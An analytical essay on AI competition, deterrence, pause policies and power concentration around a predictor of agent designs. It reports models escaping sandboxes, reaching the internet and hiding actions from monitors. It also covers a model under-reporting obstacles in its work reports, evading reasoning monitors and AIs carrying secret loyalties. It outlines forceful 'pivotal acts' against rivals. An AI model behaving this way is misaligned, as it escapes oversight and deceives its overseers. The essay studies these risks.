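These pressures don't necessarily increase as the lead grows. In another cycling comparison, Bostrom points out that a rider close behind the leader is sheltered from the wind but loses that shelter by falling too far back. A rival four months behind can learn from the holder's publications and products, and from staff it hires away. A rival three years behind may not understand what it sees, or have the chips and tools to run it.

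### Sabotage by rivals

Rivals that can't catch up might try to stop the holder. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state would see a rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence as a threat to its survival, whether the rival succeeded or lost control of the system. The state would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished. It could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoiled training runs, then attack power stations or cooling systems, and finally bomb data centres. They argued that states would expect this and so would not make the attempt.

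*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that data centres are so easy to sabotage that the great powers already deter each other in this way. To keep the situation stable, it recommends that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let others verify what their AI projects are doing.

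The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that deterring a rival from building superintelligence works only if states can tell how close that rival is to dominance. States can count chips and photograph data centres, but this reveals little about an algorithmic breakthrough. A state may therefore miss the signs and act too late, or misread them and attack a project that was no threat.

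A predictor of agent designs could make a company's lead harder for rivals to detect or to end by sabotage. Screening thousands of descriptions of agents might take little computing power compared with training them, so the company might look ordinary from outside until it began to train the few designs it had chosen. A strike on its data centre would delay it, but the record of which designs work would survive in any copy kept elsewhere.

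Rivals might still be able to deter the holder of a predictor by threatening to attack. Training the predictor could take as much computing power as training a leading model, which rivals would notice. AI companies also employ thousands of people and leak a good deal, so spies may learn things that satellite images don't show. The risk of an attack could deter the holder even if an attack wasn't certain. But the threat would probably restrain a state or a company with a few giant data centres more than it would a small organisation whose main asset was its knowledge.

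### Insight without computing power

Such an organisation would have a different difficulty, since it might know which agents to build and be unable to build them. Cunningham and colleagues give a deliberately extreme formula for a world in which better algorithms only help developers who have the computing power to use them:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose capability is T × min(A, T), where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is computing power, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. A nonprofit with excellent designs (A = 100) but little computing power (T = 10) has a capability of 10 × 10 = 100, the same as it would have with A = 10. A large company with A = 20 and T = 100 has a capability of 100 × 20 = 2,000. If the company used the nonprofit's designs on its own chips, it would reach 100 × 100 = 10,000.

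The real relationship is surely less rigid. The researchers suggest that algorithms may favour large scale partly because developers have been building ever larger systems and looking for methods that suit them. A nonprofit could use its predictor to search specifically for designs that work well on few chips. But if the formula is even roughly right, the nonprofit has strong reasons to find a partner, and so does the company, which stands to become five times as capable.

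The nonprofit would have to offer something in exchange for the chips, and some offers would give away more of its lead than others.

| What the nonprofit gives | What the partner gets | What the nonprofit still controls |
|---|---|---|
| A short list of flagged designs | About 13 designs to try, one of which probably works | The reasons, the rejected designs and all future questions |
| The same list with explanations | An understanding of why those designs should work, which it can apply to others | The predictor and its record |
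| A standing right to ask questions | Design insight on any subject it chooses, for as long as the deal lasts | The power to refuse or end access, and a view of what the partner asks |
| A copy of the weights | Everything the predictor can do, on the partner's own machines | Very little beyond what the contract promises |

Even the first of these deals would shift the lead to the partner, because the partner would train the agent and therefore have it. The nonprofit could ask for some control over the agent in return, such as a veto on its release or an inspector at the training site. The nonprofit's bargaining position would be strongest before the first deal, when the partner would otherwise need about 200 trials to find each working design. It would weaken once the partner had learned enough to search well on its own, or if another organisation built a predictor.

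Something similar happened to OpenAI. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 but set up a commercial arm to pay for computing power, and Microsoft invested a billion dollars in that arm in 2019. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and in 2020 got an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's most capable language model at the time. Other customers could still use GPT-3 through OpenAI's service, but Microsoft had access to the underlying model.

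## The argument that a careful holder should lead

A nonprofit that trades its best designs for chips may also lose its say in how carefully its partner builds the agents. Some people think a careful holder should therefore try to stay in front. The case for this, the safe-lead argument, has five premises:

1. Someone will build very capable agents, whatever the careful holder does.
2. A good predictor gives its holder both the ability to build such agents and the knowledge to keep them safe.
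3. The holder will spend its lead on caution.
4. The holder's safe agents can protect other people from unsafe ones.
5. The holder will stay trustworthy once it is ahead.

If all five premises are true, the world is safer with a careful holder in the lead than with a careless one, or with several developers tied. Someone who thinks each premise is 80% likely, given the earlier ones, would put the chance that all five are true at 0.8^5, or about 33%. That is a lower limit on the chance that the conclusion is true, since a holder that fell short on one premise might still be better than whoever would lead instead.

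### Whether someone will build them anyway

Bengio and colleagues want a safe superintelligent agent as a defence because they think treaties and regulation can't stop everyone from building a dangerous one. A state might use an uncontrolled superintelligence to threaten others. Some operators might underestimate the danger or decide that the profits justified the risk, and some people would like superintelligent machines to replace humanity.

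Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also expects others to build powerful AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. With many groups able to build it, he thinks how they do so matters enormously. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei calling a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

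Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Nobody would need to lead during the pause. He also doubts that a careful leader would have enough time, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei himself writes that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A careful American holder could use up that whole lead and still not know how to build a safe superintelligence.

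A pause would have to hold for years, and cheating might be hard to detect if screening agent designs took little computing power. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down. He and Amodei therefore disagree mostly about what to try first.

The first premise is more convincing over several decades than over the next few years. It is also partly self-fulfilling, since a company that builds because it expects its rivals to build gives those rivals the same reason to build.

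A predictor would be useful during a pause as well. People could ask it whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible, and nobody would need a lead in building agents to do so. Bengio's group also wanted to know whether the assurance of safety could be firm or only probabilistic, and whether some path of research would give strong assurance at every step.

### Two kinds of answer from one predictor

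Developers without a predictor often learn that an agent is unsafe only after something has gone wrong. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that nobody, including him, can guarantee that today's method of patching models will fail, but that he does not accept even a 1% chance of a terrible outcome. A good predictor would at least let its holder estimate that chance and compare it with 1%.

Engineers can check the predictor's answers about capability much sooner than its answers about safety. A week's trial shows whether an agent can manage a software project, but not whether it would escape after a year. The holder will therefore catch most of the predictor's mistakes about capability and miss many of its mistakes about safety.

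In the earlier screening example, 80 of the flagged designs would work. Suppose half of these would also stay safe, and a second query about safety passes 90% of the safe designs and 20% of the unsafe ones. It would pass 36 safe designs and 8 unsafe ones, lowering the unsafe share from 50% to 18%. A company that picked five of these 44 designs at random and built them would still have about a 65% chance of building at least one unsafe agent.

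The holder could use a stricter threshold for the safety query. If the query passed half of the safe designs and 2% of the unsafe ones, about 4% of the designs that passed would be unsafe. The holder would discard many good designs and have to screen more candidates, which is one way to use its lead for caution. But it could also skip the safety query, because the answer about capability brings in money sooner.

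The second premise therefore depends on how often the predictor passes unsafe designs as safe, and nobody has measured this. The premise would also fail if no safe design existed, which Bengio's group considers an open possibility. A predictor that revealed this would be valuable, but its holder would have no safe agents to protect anyone with.

### How a close race reduces caution

A holder that knows how to be careful may be unable to do so without losing its lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice between safety and speed as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first, so each unit of safety reduces a team's speed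 by one unit. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who succeeds when e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1. When µ is small, the teams' capabilities differ little, so a team can overtake almost any rival by skimping on safety.

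The researchers looked for the Nash equilibrium, the state in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The result depends on what the teams know:

- If no team knows any capabilities, even its own, each chooses s = µ / (en).
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x / (en − e + 1).
- If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader wins and chooses s = Δ / e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

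If a formula gives more than 1, the team takes full precautions. The first formula comes from weighing the effects of a very small cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to the team than losing. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n.

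Suppose µ = 2 and e = 1, and team A has a capability of 1.6 while team B has 1.2. If neither team knows either capability, both choose s = 2 / (1 × 2) = 1, and A wins with complete safety. If each knows only its own capability, A chooses 1.6 / 2 = 0.8 and B chooses 0.6. A still wins, but with a 20% chance of disaster. If both know both capabilities, A's lead is 0.4, so its safety is also 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

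With full information, A's score is 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2. B can match that only by taking no precautions, which would make a disaster certain if it won. If A were any more careful, B could win with some chance of avoiding disaster, and would prefer that to letting A succeed. A therefore takes exactly as much care as its lead allows. It would need a lead of 1 to be completely safe.

The table gives the chance of disaster for µ = 2, averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have.

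| Race | No team knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does too. But more teams can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

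Information about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and his colleagues found that it is always safest when no team knows anything about them. But information can help when one team is far ahead. If B's capability were 0.4 instead of 1.2, A would choose a safety level of 0.8 when it knew only its own capability, and complete safety once it also knew B's.

These results partly support the third premise, since a larger lead does allow more caution. A predictor could also reduce the speed lost to caution. If it halved the speed A lost for each unit of safety, the same lead of 0.4 would allow a safety level of 0.8. But a predictor that forecasts what rivals are building would also move the race towards full information, which is bad for safety when the lead is small.

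The safe-lead argument can itself increase enmity, and the race becomes more dangerous if every developer applies the argument to itself. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) writes that each American company believes it must get there first because only it will deploy the technology morally. A company that believes this has an enmity e close to 1. In the two-team case with full information, A would choose a safety level of 0.8 if e were 0.5, but only 0.4 if e were 1.

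The model assumes a single race with one winner, and it leaves out regulators and small accidents that might frighten the teams into being more careful. AI developers had several such accidents in 2026.

### Pauses and pause policies in 2026

Anthropic's first policy on catastrophic risk, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how the company replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026.

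Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, makes the company's commitments depend on its competitors. Under one commitment, Anthropic would delay development and deployment if it had built, or was about to build, a "highly capable" model and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. A highly capable model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that doubles the pace of AI progress. The delay would last until Anthropic had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed that it had a significant lead. The commitment doesn't define "significant" in months.

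Anthropic has also committed that if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will match or exceed them, delaying if necessary. It has made no firm commitment to delay if a careless rival is close behind, though it says it would strongly consider pausing. In April, it clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances.

Anthropic's reason is similar to the safe-lead argument. If one responsible developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an EA Forum post by someone who had pushed for the change, adds that the policy had always allowed the company to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar commitments.

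The two-team case gives some reason to doubt that pausing alone makes things worse. If A committed itself to complete safety whatever B did, its score would be 0.6. B could then win with a safety level just under 0.6, and the chance of disaster would be about 40%, compared with 60% when A competes to stay ahead. With e = 1 and full information, the leader makes the world safer by giving up a lead below 0.5 and by keeping a larger one. This assumes that B becomes more careful when A does, which a careless rival might not do, and that no third team is close behind B.

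OpenAI's conduct shows that a developer may pause training without a large lead. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for two weeks the company paused the training that was preparing its latest models for release, and it restarted its largest planned run on 28 August.

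In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

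METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

OpenAI also held back a release, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against its unauthorised behaviour. Seven weeks later the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, days before Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

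GPT-6.2 Astra does not seem to have been much safer than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the two models did about equally well on most tests of alignment. The newer model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI did strengthen the safeguards around it. The company may have held GPT-6.2 to the standard that GPT-6 had met and GPT-6.1 had not.

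Anthropic delayed a training run before any incident forced it to. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on 30 November that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, until at least January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei saying that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment. Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Roger Dearnaley commented on that post that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work.

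| What the developer held back | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training to prepare its latest models for release, August | Two weeks | An unreleased model escaped its sandbox |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models, September | 11 days | A research model reached the internet |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Scrapped, with a successor after seven weeks | It did not reliably stay within its authority |
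| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, November | At least six weeks | The company adopted a higher standard of security and alignment |

In these cases, both companies were more cautious than the model would predict. They stopped for a while despite having close rivals. Fear of accidents, public pressure and the risk of new regulation can make a developer careful even without a lead.

The delays were short, however. Eleven days is about 9% of a four-month lead, and six weeks is about 35%. Neither company has shown that it would pause for a year, or that it would keep pausing while a rival overtook it. Three of the four decisions followed bad behaviour by a model, so they are weak evidence of what a developer would do if its models seemed safe.

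A holder with a much larger lead could pause for longer without losing it, and under a policy like Anthropic's it would sometimes have to. But it would also face less outside pressure to pause. If it kept its best agents to itself, few people would know that it had anything to pause. The holder would also judge for itself whether it had a "significant lead". And a policy of this kind requires least when the race is close, which is when the two-team case is most dangerous.

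AI companies are already discussing whether to keep their strongest models private. *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (Exame, 2026), citing Axios, reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said in November that their next models were more capable than any released system and harder to control. Another option under discussion was to stop training more advanced models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there were reliable ways to control them, but neither company had committed to a general halt. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the risk.

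A developer may not need to lead to make its rivals more careful. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which one company shows that responsible practices are possible and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), likes this but notes that a company can do it from second place. He also thinks that Anthropic's race to superintelligence encourages others to race. Amodei writes that his company has given up revenue and large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't.

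### Protecting others without attacking them

A careful holder protects the rest of the world only if its agents can counter unsafe ones. Such a defence would clearly be needed if a rogue agent could copy itself faster than people can respond, but Bengio's group doesn't describe how the defence would work.

Even if the defence works, it may come too late. If building an agent safely takes six months longer than building it carelessly, and a careless rival is four months behind, the unsafe agent will appear two months before the safe one. To have its defences ready first, the holder needs a lead longer than the extra time for safety plus the time needed to put the defences in place. If it pauses for longer than its lead allows, the unsafe agent may arrive first, so the third premise can undermine the fourth.

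One way to gain time is to stop rivals. People in AI safety circles call a single action that would permanently remove the danger a "pivotal act". The usual example is the first group with safe, very capable AI shutting down every other project by force. Andrew Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) lists methods such as hacking competitors and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their chips, organising mass media campaigns against them, or making threats. Critch agrees that if a group develops such AI and the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AI that kills everybody, but he still rejects the idea that the group should use force.

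His main objection is that planning to use force does harm long before anyone uses it. A company with such a plan has to hire people who accept hostility to the rest of the world. Other institutions stop trusting it, and new employees who question the plan look like traitors. Staff who leave tell competitors, who then fear for their property and even their safety, so they race harder and take more risks. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, the plan raises e. If the company does get ahead, it will be under pressure to act before anyone can stop it.

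Critch also thinks people who argue for force overlook what others could do. A developer will probably reach surprising capabilities before it reaches the most powerful AI. It can demonstrate them to neutral outsiders with influence, who may then support regulation. He accepts that humanity should have ways to destroy the hardware behind a runaway AI in an emergency, but thinks AI companies should not be the ones to develop them. His follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), proposes that many people and institutions share the work of changing course. This would take more coordination than a single act, but less extreme risk-taking.

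Several readers replied that he was too hopeful about outsiders. One pointed out that people who favour a pivotal act imagine a world where most organisations don't worry about extinction, so telling a developer to leave the job to the United Nations doesn't help if the UN can't be persuaded to care. Another thought every realistic plan needs both technical and political ability, and a group with less of one needs more of the other.

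Events since then partly support Critch. In September 2026, after AI agents had escaped their developers' control, the UN Security Council met to discuss the danger, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke alongside Bengio. But in his essay of 8 October, Bengio wrote that he didn't expect enough government regulation in time, even though the companies were asking for it.

Another of Critch's readers suggested that a leading project could help people withstand unsafe AI without attacking rivals. It could deploy vaccines against engineered viruses, threaten to shut down any AI that tried to harm many people, and help others make agreements. Its lead might also grow peacefully as it earned more money and did more research. The reader later conceded that the time and cost of being safe might let less cautious projects overtake it.

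Rivals have much less to fear from defensive measures than from a plan to destroy their chips. But the measures would need to work against many kinds of attack, while an unsafe agent might need only one that succeeds. The fourth premise is therefore most plausible when the defences are strong and the holder has time to deploy them before they are needed. If the defences are weak, the holder will be tempted to use force, and Critch's objections apply.

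### Staying trustworthy

The last premise is that a careful organisation can set up checks on itself before it gets ahead. Under Anthropic's policy, a trust outside the management gets regular briefings on risk, outside experts review the company's risk reports, and employees can report breaches anonymously. Bengio argues that LawZero is in a better position than the companies because it has no shareholders and is racing toward a different goal, which is to avoid losing control of AI. He wrote in October that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to its work.

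However, the holder can change many of these checks. Anthropic's management proposes changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company used this process in 2026 to drop its commitment to pause, after less than two and a half years, as its competitors advanced. In July it also cut the number of people entitled to see its full risk reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, because some of the information was very sensitive. One change strengthened the checks, when the trust gained the power in April to approve the outside reviewers. But a company that has revised its promises under competitive pressure might revise them again if tempted by power, and a trusted holder could then abuse its position.

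Defenders of the safe-lead argument can answer that a holder only has to be more trustworthy than whoever would lead in its place. That is fair if the alternative is known to be reckless, but OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors can all make the same claim, each with some evidence. Bengio rejects the companies' claim, arguing that none of them is ready to build AI safely. If LawZero's predictor works, LawZero will be asking people to believe something similar about itself. It has no shareholders, which removes one reason to cut corners, but it would still need money and chips, and the governments that supply them may want to be ahead of other countries.

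## How control of the predictor could concentrate power

Even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to govern and workers to keep the economy going, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Many of these people are reluctant to carry out illegal or cruel orders, and the researchers call this reluctance a crucial check on power throughout history. Established democracies rarely have coups, partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

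Suppose it takes 500 people to carry out an illegal order, and each has a 99% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 500 obey is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The true chance would be higher, because real soldiers and officials influence each other, and one who believes a coup has already succeeded may go along with it. But 500 copies of one AI agent have the same training and will usually respond to the same order in the same way. If one copy has a 99% chance of obeying, the chance that all 500 obey is also close to 99%.

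Power concentration happens when a small group gains control over others that existing checks can no longer limit or reverse. Forethought's researchers identify three risk factors that could let a group, or even one person, do this with AI more capable than the best human experts: an AI workforce loyal only to its leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to dangerous capabilities. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are most likely to try. Any of them could control a predictor of agent designs.

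### Agents that obey one leader

Forethought's researchers don't expect AI systems to obey their leaders blindly by default, because many people will want the systems in governments and armies to follow the law. But leaders have legitimate authority, and even those with no plans to seize power would like systems that do as they say. In one of their scenarios, an AI company trains a system to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but the managers argue these would slow the work. In another scenario, an army in a crisis buys robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first.

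The right behaviour can also be hard to determine. In a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may disagree about which orders are legal, and an AI system may not know enough to judge between them.

A good predictor would help its holder find agents that can do people's jobs, so the holder could replace those people sooner. A company that once needed 1,000 engineers might need only 30, leaving fewer people who could object to what the company does or report it to a regulator.

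The holder's safety checks might not catch an agent that obeys illegal orders. The earlier safety query tested whether an agent would escape its operators' control, and an agent that carries out every order would pass. The holder would have to check separately whether the agent would refuse an illegal order, and a holder that wanted obedience could treat a refusal as a fault.

A government that held the predictor would pose a different danger, because governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce minor laws strictly against opponents and watch far more people than any police force can now. Forethought is especially concerned about institutions meant to restrain the leader, such as electoral commissions, where loyal AI systems could replace officials who might have refused the leader's demands.

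### Secret loyalties

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve one institution while working for someone else. Forethought's researchers think the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company. In April 2025 they thought it would be very difficult to give a major AI system such a loyalty without anyone noticing, because it took a lot of technical work and developers could train models to deceive only in basic ways that were easy to discover.

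They expected this to become easier as AI took over AI research, because fewer people would see the work. A system that helped build its successors could also pass its loyalty on to them. A loyalty that began inside a company could therefore reach a government's systems much later, after the people who might have noticed the original change had left.

Outside auditors might fail to detect a model's secret loyalty even if detection were possible in principle. The company that made the model might have better AI than they do, or might not let them see the training data and the model's internals. The holder of a good predictor would have both advantages, because it would know which faults tests tend to miss and could decide what the auditors saw.

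But a predictor could also help the auditors if they had access to one. Suppose they think there is a 2% chance that an agent has a secret loyalty. They give the predictor the agent's test results, and it flags 90% of agents that have such a loyalty and 5% of those that don't. After a flag, the probability is

0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.27

If the auditors could also give the predictor the training data and code, and this cut the false flags to 0.5%, a flag would raise the probability to 79%. With this extra information, a flag from the same predictor would be strong enough evidence to justify keeping the agent out of a ministry or an army.

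An ordinary AI model might make a poor auditor, since a company that put a secret loyalty into its agents could have put the same one into the model that checks them. A system with no stake in its answers would suit the work better. Scientist AI's explanations could also show an auditor what had raised the probability. Nobody has tested this use, and a predictor would have very few known examples of secret loyalties to learn from.

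### Capabilities that only a few people have

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to AI systems that are very good at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or hacking. People could keep one another in check if everyone had such systems, but Forethought gives two reasons to expect unequal access. The number of companies at the frontier may shrink as costs rise, and the people at the top of each company may get much better access than everyone else. Developers have good reason to restrict access to dangerous capabilities, but a chief executive could demand an exemption for the sake of productivity, and a head of state could demand one for national security.

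Researchers have estimated that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert. One person with exclusive use of these copies could get more strategic advice than any government gets from its whole staff.

Restricting a predictor for safety reasons could give its holder exclusive access to some of its answers. A stricter guardrail would withhold more answers from the public, but the holder could still read them unless the scaffold also hid them from the holder's own staff.

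A predictor that accepts almost any factual statement could also forecast politics. Its holder could ask how a court was likely to rule, or whether legislators would support a bill that weakened a regulator. Lobbyists already try to predict such decisions, and asking is usually legal. But a predictor's advantage may be smaller here than in software. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that data about people and society consist mostly of what someone has said, and that the predictor should give probabilities far from 0 and 1 where the evidence is thin.

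The risk factors reinforce one another. Someone with exclusive access to powerful AI could get better advice on persuading an institution to adopt loyal agents. A workforce that obeys one executive would be less likely to report attempts to build secret loyalties into the next model. But each step would need the cooperation of people outside the company, such as the officials who buy the system and the customers who keep using it.

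### A system that cannot refuse

The main reason to build a predictor with no goals is that it would not seek power. But because it has no goals, it also would not refuse to help someone else seek power. An honest predictor would answer a tyrant's questions the same way it answers a scientist's, just as a weather model gives the same forecast to a general planning an invasion and to a farmer.

Some developers try to make their AI models able to refuse, as human workers can. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, the document tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and adds, "This is true even if the request comes from Anthropic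 itself."

This is an aim and doesn't prove that Claude would refuse. Anthropic says that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. It also says that it wrote the constitution for its general-access models, and that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. Those specialised models may include the ones whose refusal would matter most, since an organisation that wants help with hacking or weapons is unlikely to use a general-access chatbot.

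Even a model that refuses may not stop its developer for long. Anthropic doesn't ask Claude for blind obedience, even to Anthropic, but it does ask Claude not to undermine the people with proper authority to correct or stop it. Claude can therefore decline a request, but it isn't supposed to resist when those people retrain it. A developer that wanted a more obedient model could try to train one, although its staff might object. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the constitution doesn't specify who is in charge of changing it or who has to approve the changes. He also thought it was too early to make it hard to amend.

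Bengio's group can't simply train the predictor to refuse in the same way. Their rule of consequence-invariance forbids training that rewards an answer for what happens afterwards, even when the aim is to prevent harm. If developers rewarded the predictor for withholding answers from would-be dictators, it would begin to develop a preference about who holds power. It might then bias its answers on the many other subjects that affect who holds power.

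Any refusal therefore has to come from the guardrail. Its designers could add power concentration to the harms it checks for, alongside deadly toxins. They might describe this harm as a small group illegally gaining control of a country.

This check is harder than the one for toxins because the guardrail needs a clear description of the harm, and people disagree about when a gain in power is illegitimate. Bengio doesn't think anyone can write a mathematical formula for harm, and he told 80,000 Hours that his system uses descriptions in ordinary language instead. When a description has several meanings, the predictor should hedge, which would often lead the guardrail to block the answer. It would also block many harmless questions about elections and company mergers.

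Power usually grows in small steps. Suppose the guardrail withholds an answer only if it would raise the log-odds of an illegal seizure of power by more than 0.5, and the predictor's holder asks 20 questions whose answers each raise them by 0.3. A guardrail that judges each answer separately would release all 20, which together raise the log-odds by 6 and take the probability from 0.1% to about 29%. The scaffold could avoid this by showing the guardrail all the earlier answers and limiting the total increase. In their safety argument, Bengio and colleagues assume but do not prove that a guardrail with a perfect predictor would keep the overall risk below the limit.

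Such a guardrail could stop a customer, or an employee acting alone, but not a holder who can raise the threshold or rewrite the description of the harm. In practice, whoever can edit the code sets the threshold, although Bengio calls it a choice for society.

Outsiders who can see the predictor's scaffold can read exactly which harms its guardrail covers, whereas nobody can read a list of Claude's values from its weights. But one programmer might be able to remove the guardrail in a few minutes, while training the refusals out of a large model takes computing power and more people, any of whom might refuse to help or tell a journalist. If someone other than the predictor's holder controlled the guardrail, it might be a stronger protection than trained refusals.

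### What the safety argument leaves out

Bengio and colleagues say their safety argument covers only harm that arises because the predictor itself has developed hidden goals. It doesn't cover people who intentionally use an honest predictor to do harm, or several predictors that interact.

The paper also excludes a case close to a secret loyalty, in which someone chooses the prior or the dataset to steer people towards harm. Training then aims at a bad target, so even a predictor that matches the target perfectly would mislead.

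Suppose a company controls the predictor, which gives a 10% chance that the company's own agents have a secret loyalty. Three former employees then make independent reports, each three times as likely if the loyalty exists as if it doesn't. Adding the reports to the dataset would raise the odds from 1:9 to 27:9, or a probability of 75%. If the company leaves them out, the predictor will still give 10%. That answer would be honest in the researchers' sense, because it would follow from the data, but anyone who relied on it would underestimate the chance of a secret loyalty.

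For this reason Bengio and colleagues require that nobody curate the dataset adversarially, but the mathematics can't guarantee that this requirement is met. A holder could also omit data for legitimate reasons, such as privacy, and outsiders might not be able to tell whether those were the real reasons.

Bostrom raised the general problem in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*. He writes that even an oracle (a question-answering AI) that works exactly as its makers intend would be a source of immense power and could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage. The operator might have no legitimate claim to this power and might not use it for the common good. He adds that using an oracle could also be very dangerous for the operator.

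Bostrom pays particular attention to who decides which questions to ask and in what order, and how the answers are reported and shared. He also suggests building an oracle that refuses to answer when it predicts that answering would be catastrophic by some rough criteria. This is similar to LawZero's guardrail and has the same weakness if the operator can change the criteria.

### Which danger Bengio thinks is likelier

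Until recently, Bengio was best known in debates about AI risk for warning that people could lose control of AI. In the April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that a worldwide dictatorship built with AI was "probably even more likely" than loss of control. He feared that a small group could use AI to watch people, shape public opinion, find and kill opponents, and develop weapons that could destroy any country that disagreed with the group. He thought such a regime would be much harder to remove than the fascist governments or the Soviet Union, which didn't have this technology.

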